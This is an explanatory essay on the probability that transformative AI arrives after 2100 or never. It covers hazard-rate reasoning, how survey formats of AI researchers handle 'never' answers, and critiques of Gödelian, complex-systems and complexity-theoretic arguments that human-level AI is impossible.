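# The chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never

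## What it means for a forecast to include "after 2100" and "never"

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters spread their probability of its arrival over many years, and most leave some for dates after 2100 or for never. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, published one such distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. His median year is 2038, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years away. Ord therefore sees an even chance that transformative AI arrives within about twelve years, and about one chance in ten that it takes more than a century. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports the same median and much the same interval from a July interview.

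The late-or-never share of a forecast is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2100. It includes the never-share, which is the probability that transformative AI never arrives. Ord's late-or-never share must be at least a tenth, and is probably a little more, because his interval ends about 25 years after 2100.

### What has to arrive

The size of either share depends on the event. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, with a short definition and a longer one. In the short definition, AI must bring about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The longer one lists three sufficient conditions:

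- AI can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

The two definitions can give different arrival dates. A system that could do most jobs meets the jobs condition on the day it exists, even if no employer ever uses it, but the short definition requires the world to have changed. Ord lists forecasting "could" instead of "will" as a common mistake about timelines.

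*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people build it into widely used products, and society measurably changes. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. The lag for AI may be much shorter, because software spreads faster than electric motors did, but any lag moves some probability past 2100.

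In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor, when every occupation could be fully automated. The median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, so more than half of the probability for full automation falls after 2100. It is hard to tell how much of the 69-year gap comes from the difference between the two events and how much from the wording of the questions, though Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by only 10 to 15 years within a single definition.

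The same caution applies when comparing individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 when Ord wrote, with a 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord was forecasting AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it had goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Some of the gap between Kokotajlo's 25 years and Ord's 100 is real disagreement, and some of it exists because Ord's definition also requires a change in the world, not only a capability. By November 2026 the gap had widened. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before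 2028.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a less restrictive term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive tasks people can do. A system that could only read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before AGI, or even if AGI never does.

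### The curve and the hazard

A timeline is easiest to read as a cumulative curve, which gives for each year the probability that transformative AI has arrived by then. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) gives three points on such a curve: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The remaining third is the probability that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never. The three points don't determine how that third divides between "after 2100" and "never". The curve might reach 100% in 2300, or it might flatten out just above two thirds. If the probability of "never" is 10%, the curve can't rise above 90%.

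The hazard is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year, given that it has not arrived before. If Karnofsky's first figure is read as exactly 10%, the average hazard is about 0.7% a year up to 2036, about 2.4% a year from then until 2060, and about 1% a year from then until 2100. If the hazard stays constant at any level above zero, the probability of "never" is zero. At 1% a year, for example, the chance that transformative AI still has not arrived after a thousand years is below one in 20,000. For "never" to have a probability above zero, the hazard must either be zero in some possible worlds or fall so fast that the yearly hazards add up to a finite sum.

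### Three routes past 2100

Transformative AI might be impossible to build. If so, it has no chance of arriving in any year, and the probability that it is impossible counts entirely toward "never."

Transformative AI might also be possible but very hard to build. Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in a discussion of AI turning evil that it might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. Karnofsky found it plausible that some forms of advanced AI are that distant, but could not find a systematic argument for the view. If transformative AI is possible but very hard, the hazard is small but positive, and most of the probability is "late".

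A catastrophe could end AI research, or governments could forbid it, before transformative AI arrives. A temporary halt would shift the cumulative probability curve to the right, while a permanent one would lower the level at which it flattens. Ord similarly distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes by default, from a moratorium, which lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Many forecasts exclude such halts by assumption. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Sarma and colleagues largely assume that present trends in investment and scaling continue. If the chance of arrival after 2100 or never is taken from such a forecast, it will be too low by whatever probability the assumption removed.

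### A worked example

The three routes produce tails of different shapes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives 75% to "easy" worlds, where the hazard is 8% a year, 20% to "hard" worlds, where it is 0.5% a year, and 5% to "impossible" worlds, where it is zero. The end of 2100 is 74 years away, so the chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived by then is 0.92 to the 74th power, or about 0.2%, in an easy world and 0.995 to the 74th power, or about 69%, in a hard one.

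| Kind of world | Starting probability | Hazard per year | Chance of no arrival by end of 2100 | Contribution to the late-or-never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| Hard | 20% | 0.5% | 69% | 13.8 points |
| Impossible | 5% | 0% | 100% | 5.0 points |
| All | 100% | | | 19.0 points |

The late-or-never share is 19%, and almost none of it comes from the easy worlds. Doubling the hazard in the easy worlds to 16% moves the median year from 2039 to 2033 but lowers the late-or-never share only from 19.0% to 18.8%. Moving ten points of probability from hard worlds to easy ones, with the hazards unchanged, lowers the share to 12%. A forecaster can therefore move the median years earlier without having a reason to change the late-or-never share. In practice, the same evidence often bears on both. Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts mainly because the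 independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. That estimate is a reason to think progress is fast in easy worlds, and also some reason to doubt that the world is a hard one.

The example also explains how a hazard can fall over time, as Karnofsky's does after 2060. If 2100 ends without transformative AI, the forecaster should have nearly ruled out the easy worlds, and should give 73% to hard worlds and 26% to impossible ones. The average hazard therefore falls from 6.1% in the first year to about 0.4% in 2101. The hazard within each world stays the same, but the average falls because the long wait is evidence that this is a hard or impossible world.

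The calculation so far leaves out the third route. To add it, suppose that each year without transformative AI also carries a 0.2% chance of something that stops it for good. The late-or-never share rises from 19% to 21%, and the never-share rises from 5% to about 12.5%. Most of the increase in the never-share comes from the hard worlds, because a longer wait gives a small yearly risk more time to add up. The permanent stop comes first about 2.5% of the time in an easy world and about 29% of the time in a hard one. Difficulty and catastrophe are separate reasons to expect no arrival, but each increases the effect of the other.

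### Percentiles, and medians "given that it arrives"

A never-share has little effect on early percentiles and a very large effect on late ones. In the original example, without the added risk of a permanent stop, the full forecast has a median of 2039 and a 90th percentile of 2303. Discarding the 5% of impossible worlds and rescaling the rest to sum to 100% changes these to 2038 and 2175. The full forecast has no 95th percentile because the curve never reaches 95%, and with a never-share above one half it would have no median either. Anyone who gives a finite date for the 90th percentile, as Ord did with 100 years, therefore implies a never-share of at most 10%.

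Published median dates often assume that the event will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and in which year this will happen if it does. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the probability of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

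The 2050 figure covers only the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100, so it doesn't mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying the forecast's probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not, is around 2057 if the chance rises roughly evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the median answers to two separate questions need not describe any one expert. The other 20% includes AGI after 2100 and no AGI at all, as well as cases where a company builds such a system but never sells it, or where the panel cannot agree on whether a system is AGI.

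Conditioning on arrival before 2100 is a form of truncation, which means dropping all outcomes after some date and usually rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Truncation removes the late-or-never share, and the rescaling raises the probability of earlier arrival. In the worked example, truncating at the end of 2100 means dividing every earlier probability by 0.81. Without any new evidence about AI, this moves the median from 2039 to 2036 and raises the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 from 43% to 54%.

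## What surveys find, and how their questions create or remove "never"

A survey's format can limit which forecasts people can give. If the form asks only for a year, a person who expects AI never to reach the threshold must enter a very distant date, write a word in a number field or leave the question blank, and the analysts must then decide how to handle the answer. Some surveys of AI researchers have offered "never" as an answer, while others converted it to a very large number or left no way to express it.

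### A box marked "never"

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. They counted 170 replies: 72 from attendees of AGI conferences in Oxford, 43 from participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29 from the hundred most cited AI authors and 26 from members of the Greek AI association. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than the AI Impacts surveys later set under the same name.

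Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They were then asked by what year they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that such a machine exists. For each probability, they could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

| Probability of HLMI | Median year, without "never" answers | Ticked "never" | Never-share that a tick implies |
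|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 (1.2%) | at least 90% |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 (4.1%) | at least 50% |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 (16.5%) | at least 10% |

A person who ticks "never" at the 90% level may still think HLMI is possible. The tick means only that their cumulative probability of HLMI never reaches 90%, so a person should tick "never" whether they see an 11% or a 100% chance that HLMI never arrives.

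The counts still limit the average probability that the group gave to "never", although Müller and Bostrom did not calculate those limits. Anyone who ticks "never" at a low probability level should also tick it at the higher ones. Two people therefore gave "never" a probability of at least 90%, five more gave it between 50% and 90%, another 21 gave it between 10% and 50%, and the remaining 142 gave it 10% or less. The average must fall between about 4% and 18%. That range covers impossibility and extreme difficulty but not catastrophes or bans, which the survey told people to ignore.

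Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians. This matters at the 90% level, where counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any date would move the median from 2075 to a later year, at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers.

The sample probably leaned towards optimists, since 42% of the replies came from the AGI conferences, whose participants gave 2065 as their median year for a 90% chance of HLMI, against 2093 for the Greek association. The "never" counts may also be unreliable. When asked on the same form which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% chose the option that no method will ever contribute. Read literally, that is close to saying HLMI will never exist, yet only 1.2% ticked "never" when asked for the year with a 10% chance of HLMI. Perhaps some people meant that no single method would be enough, or perhaps they gave less absolute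 answers when asked for probabilities.

A much larger "never" vote comes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, whose results Müller and Bostrom also published. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 participants, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years". "Every other aspect" is a demanding standard. Each participant also had only one vote, so someone who thought "never" slightly more likely than any other option would vote the same way as someone who was certain of it, and the 41% can't be read as a probability.

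### Three answers and a fitted curve

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has collected many more answers by surveying authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a journal article published in October 2025, reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. That month, Grace wrote in *FAQ* (2025) that a fourth round had taken place in 2024 and that its results were coming soon, but in May 2026 the AI Impacts blog still listed no results from it.

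Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, in one of two randomly assigned formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimated how many years it would take until the milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, or 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI.

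Neither format had a "never" box. In the fixed-probabilities format, a sceptic could still type "never" or "infinity" where the form expected a number. Respondents couldn't express "never" in the fixed-years format, because a low probability for the last year is compatible with both arrival soon afterwards and no arrival.

To get from three points to a whole curve, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its cumulative curve gives the probability that the milestone has arrived within *t* years:

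F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. The analysts fitted each curve by choosing the pair that minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. They then averaged the heights of all the individual curves for each year.

Γ(k) is the same integral taken to infinity, so F(t) approaches 1 as *t* grows, for any *k* and *θ*. A gamma curve therefore cannot level off at 90%, however slowly it rises. As a result, the method assigns every respondent a zero probability of "never", even those who typed "never".

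In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced those typed answers with the latest year that any other respondent gave. For 2023, they used 100,000,000 years instead. They report that the results were insensitive to the exact upper bound. One reason is that the fitted curve can miss a "never" answer. Suppose someone answers 50 years for a 10% chance, 200 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance. The best-fitting gamma curve runs through the two dated answers but reaches 90% after a little over 500 years and 99% in under 1,000. Replacing "never" with one million years instead of 100 million would not change the curve.

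*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found the same pattern in the real data. When a gamma curve fits badly, it tends to match two of a respondent's three answers and miss the other, which is always the one at 10% or 90%. This badly distorts some individuals' views, but when Adamczewski refitted the data with curves that pass through all three points, the average across respondents barely changed.

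The fixed-years format raises a harder problem, because respondents give no probabilities for dates after 2100. For full automation of labor, the median answers in 2023 were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve through these points, with a never-share of zero, gives about 20% by the end of 2100 and reaches 50% around 2180. A somewhat steeper gamma curve, halved in height to represent a never-share of 50%, fits the three answers just as well. It also gives close to 20% by the end of 2100, but it levels off at 50%. The late-or-never share is about 80% in both cases, but the answers can't distinguish a never-share of zero from one of 50%.

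### How rarely people type "never"

The raw averages can be used to estimate how many respondents wrote "never" when they had no box to tick for it. Each such answer counts as 100 million years, so even a few dominate the mean. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI is 457,000 years. Four "never" answers among the 875 people who had that format, or about 0.5%, would produce almost exactly this figure. The mean wait for a 50% chance is 1,310 years, so nobody can have written "never" for that question. For full automation of labor, the same method gives an estimated rate of about 0.5% at the 10% level and 1% at the 90% level.

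In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never" at the 90% level. These respondents came from different groups and answered a decade earlier, before much of the progress that might have changed sceptics' minds. But they were judging an easier milestone, and many had come from conferences devoted to building AGI, both of which should have lowered the rate. The "never" box is the most likely explanation for much of the difference. It is easy to tick and shows that "never" is an acceptable answer, whereas a blank number field suggests that there must be a number.

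### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys asked one question about human-level performance at every task (HLMI) and another about every occupation (full automation of labor). For both, the surveys asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

| Year in which the average curve reaches the given level | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
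|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 results give full automation of labor a much higher probability of arriving after 2100 or never than HLMI, even though occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. In Adamczewski's reproduction of those results, the HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, which leaves slightly more than 20% for after 2100 or never. The curve for full automation of labor passes 50% only after 2100 and reaches 80% in 2843.

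Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what causes the gap. One possible cause is the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, which preceded only the HLMI question. A respondent who feared a war or a ban could account for it in the forecast for full automation but not in the forecast for HLMI. This can explain only part of the gap, because the 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are already ten years apart, and few people can have expected a disruption large enough to cause that difference within a few years of the survey.

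The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question on full automation, respondents forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who has read an abstract phrase about "every task". Thinking about even a single job seems to lead to later dates. The 2023 respondents dated the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI, although HLMI would cover all the tasks of both.

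The answer format also has a large effect. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. For full automation, the median fixed-probabilities answers were 40, 70 and 100 years. Interpolating between them gives roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2100. That leaves about 40% for late or never, compared with about 80% from the fixed-years answers. Respondents received their format at random, so the two groups should have held the same views on average.

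### The average conceals two camps

Adamczewski's histograms show that researchers in 2023 were divided over full automation. For both 2080 and 2100, the individual curves form a large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so many researchers were almost sure that full automation would be feasible by then and many were almost sure that it would not. The average, slightly more than 50% for full automation after 2100, falls between these clusters and does not describe a typical researcher. Forecasts for HLMI vary widely but do not split in this way.

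The split also explains why the average can stay below 80% for eight centuries even though every curve must approach 100%. By 2500, most of the individual curves for full automation are close to 100%, but a minority are still low and hold the average down. Over the next few centuries, a minority that expects an extremely long wait lowers the average in the same way as a minority that expects no arrival.

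Adamczewski used the median respondent's probability in each year rather than the mean, and pooled the answers on tasks and occupations with equal weight. The pooled curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement. It seems worse for estimating the chance of very late arrival or "never", because these are minority views and a median discards minority views. If 16% of respondents thought a milestone impossible and everyone else was certain it would arrive by 2100, the median probability of arrival after 2100 or never would be 0%, while the mean would be 16%.

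### Panels and platforms

For its March 2025 report, the Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question concerned only one route to AGI and gave no date, so a respondent who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2035 could have agreed with the majority. This limits what the figure shows about timing, though commentators sometimes cite it as evidence that AGI is remote. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, about a third of respondents listed completely unknown methods among the most likely contributors to HLMI, yet the median respondent still gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040.

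The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks about 2100 directly. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave a median of 20%, although their median year, if agreement comes, was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The institute's summary of the question includes no instruction to set disruption aside, so the 20% can include catastrophes and bans, unlike the HLMI figures from AI Impacts.

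Another question in the same survey is closer to transformative AI. Experts estimated how AI's impact in 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. On average they gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, the highest, which makes a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to agriculture's. Their answers on AGI imply a chance of about 20% by 2039. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a mean and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that the panel's late-or-never share for transformative AI could be smaller than its 20% for AGI. The question doesn't cover the years after 2040, so it can't confirm this.

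On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, a question about a date can have an open-ended range, so that forecasters assign some probability to everything after the last date. This keeps late arrival and "never" in the forecast but doesn't separate them. People who quote the platform usually give only its median. Grace and colleagues, for example, report that its median for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. That change doesn't show whether the probability beyond the last date shrank, because faster progress in "easy" worlds can make the median earlier while leaving the late-or-never share almost unchanged.

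### How much weight the tail can bear

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and treat the large effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of the answers. Small probabilities are especially hard to elicit. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two question formats. The estimates were much lower when the researchers supplied examples of low-probability events. Estimates of a few percent for "never" may be just as sensitive to the question's format. Someone who writes 5% for "never" may mean one chance in twenty, or only that it seems unlikely.

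Who replies to a survey affects the forecasts less than whether the question asks about tasks or occupations, which changes the answer by 69 years. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their own field. In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, after an invitation that described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. By that measure, a fully representative sample would have given earlier dates.

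There is some evidence that even recent panels underestimate AI progress. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A panel that underestimates progress over eight months may also assign too much probability to transformative AI arriving after 2100, but the inference is weak because that probability depends mostly on whether some obstacle will stop progress altogether.

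Surveys support a late-or-never share of around 20% when they ask about HLMI or AGI, and a much less stable figure above 50% when they ask about every occupation. They offer very little evidence on the never-share alone. Müller and Bostrom's "never" box gives a range of 4% to 18%, based on 170 replies that are more than 13 years old and concern a milestone well short of today's definitions of AGI. Later surveys have been larger and more careful, but they did not include a "never" box.

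## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible or out of practical reach

Three arguments that human-level AI is impossible or out of practical reach are precise enough to examine step by step. J.R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue from mathematical logic, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith from the behaviour of complex systems, and Iris van Rooij and colleagues from the theory of computation. They conclude that no machine can equal the human mind, or that nobody can train a machine to behave as a human does. Even if they are right, transformative AI might still arrive, because it doesn't have to resemble a mind.

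### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any such system S is incomplete if it covers simple arithmetic and is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation). His method constructs a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in S". If S contained a proof of G, it would also contain a proof that this proof exists. S would then prove both G and the negation of G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore contains no proof of G, which means that G is true.

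In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J.R. Lucas used this result to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the statements of arithmetic that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent and covers simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce S's Gödel sentence G as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
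4. Therefore no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine corresponds to a new system with its own Gödel sentence. The same is true of a machine with a built-in procedure for generating Gödel sentences. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name one definite machine, and he then finds something that machine cannot do.

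The standard reply is that people can't see that G is true unless they know that S is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* traces this reply to the logician Hartley Rogers and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who both raised it before Lucas published. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that conditional too. If people are machines, S describes their own reasoning, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so a person is in the same position as the machine.

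Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they drop when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine could prove any statement. He also suggested that people have to assume they are consistent in order to think. But people can assume this without knowing it, and a machine could also be built to drop contradictions when it detects them. Lucas also pointed out that logicians have proved some systems consistent by reasoning from outside them. But that reasoning must itself be consistent, and it isn't clear how people could reason from outside their own minds to check.

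Penrose, a physicist, gave a different version in the 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can know to be true. The mathematician knows that their own reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that F describes the mathematician. The mathematician therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, and by assumption the mathematician can know only what F′ proves. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no formal system captures the mathematician's reasoning.

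Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this version more interesting than the older one, although most commentators had ignored it. He objected to the claim that mathematicians know their own reasoning to be sound, arguing that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, the contradiction is no evidence against the assumption that F captures the reasoning. The history of mathematics also gives reason to doubt the claim, since nobody exposed the error in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors and that only their "unassailable" beliefs need to be sound, but critics found the term too vague to settle the matter.

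Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. If the second is true, people could still be machines with limits of their own.

Lucas's argument would hardly affect forecasts of transformative AI even if it were sound. Lucas accepted that a machine might outdo a human mind "in nearly all respects" and called the question it cannot answer rather trivial. No ordinary job requires workers to assert the Gödel sentence of their own formal system. Penrose's view could matter more because he holds that conscious understanding comes from quantum processes in the brain that no computer can reproduce. If ordinary scientific work depends on those processes, computers should fall short at it. Even then, engineers might build a device that uses the same physics.

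### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, aim at a much larger target than one unprovable sentence. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, hold that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
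2. Nobody can model systems of this sort mathematically in a way that allows them to operate inside a computer.
3. Therefore no AI can equal or exceed human intelligence.

The core argument is unchanged in the revised second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025).

The conclusion follows only with a further premise, which is the argument's weakest point, that a computer must run a model of the brain to equal its intelligence. Engineers already build systems that play chess or write software better than most people without modelling anyone's brain. To defend the premise, one would need to show that general intelligence is different, so that no other kind of system could have it.

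The claim that brains can't be modelled is also ambiguous. It is plausible if modelling a brain means predicting what a particular person will do over a long period, since small errors in describing a complex system can grow until the prediction is useless. But an AI could respond to a customer or a laboratory result as competently as a person without responding exactly as any specific person would. Similarly, a weather model can produce a realistic year of weather even though it can't forecast the rain on a given day next year.

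Smith has also said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus, adding, "We are not holding our breath" (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022). If such a revolution could remove the barriers, then this kind of AI is out of reach only with present mathematics. That would be a reason to expect it late, but it wouldn't prove that it will never arrive.

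If correct, this argument would rule out more than the other two. An AI that could not handle complex systems might fail at running a company, treating patients or conducting experiments, which together make up much of the economy. Some forms of transformative AI would still be possible. A system that discovered new materials or wrote nearly all the world's software could have enormous effects while people did the work it could not.

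### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who works under highly idealised conditions and wants to produce human-like AI by learning from data on human behaviour. They claim to prove that even this engineer's task is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Guerzhoy sets out the formal problem and disputes the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024).

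The problem, called AI-by-Learning, starts with a size limit K and a way of sampling from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with a human behaviour *b*. The task is to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than K, such that:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set appropriate in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. Picking a behaviour at random succeeds with probability |B_s| / |B|, so A only has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(n). The learning method only has to find such an algorithm with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

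The proof is a reduction, which means that it turns a problem already known to be hard into the new one. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples (x, y), where *y* is a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, efficient program predicts *y* perfectly from *x*, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which. The reduction then runs as follows:

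1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour.
3. If a perfect program exists, M can find a program that beats guessing. If none exists, M can't, and a test on new samples reveals the difference.
4. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so if that problem is intractable, M cannot exist.

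Guerzhoy objects that the proof uses D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but any distribution that an efficient process can sample in the formal proof. A method that learns well from human behaviour could fail on the artificial samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then nobody could use it to solve the hard problem. If D can be any such distribution, the theorem holds, but it shows only that some easily computed functions can't be learned from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

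Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if it worked, would rule out machine learning that is known to succeed. Every step still holds if human behaviour is replaced with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test for image recognition, yet engineers trained successful ImageNet classifiers in 2012. The same steps would make it intractable to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than average, which is easy. Human behaviour, like images, has regularities that a learning method can exploit. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess.

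Repairing the proof would require describing human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and showing that no learning method suits its structure. One might try to base the proof on the hardest things people do, such as working through an encryption procedure with pen and paper. Nobody could learn that procedure from its inputs and outputs alone, but learning it may become easy if the training data include the intermediate steps or a program that performs them. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI to be unlearnable, and does not claim to have proved that it is learnable.

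Even a repaired theorem would be hard to turn into a forecast. Language models already predict what people will write next far better than chance, which is the kind of success the formal problem requires. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem describes only how the required computing resources grow with *n*. For the same reason, it doesn't give the resources needed for situations of the size people face. The theorem also covers only AI that learns human-like behaviour from human data. As Ord explained in Wiblin's interview, recent progress in mathematics and coding came from letting models attempt a problem repeatedly, checking each answer and reinforcing what worked. That training does not require a sample of human behaviour for each problem.

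### AI's mathematical results as a test

Penrose argued that the limits of computers show up in mathematics, so mathematics is a good place to look for evidence. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released hundreds of further results. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude model, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859, bears on the distribution of prime numbers, and was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

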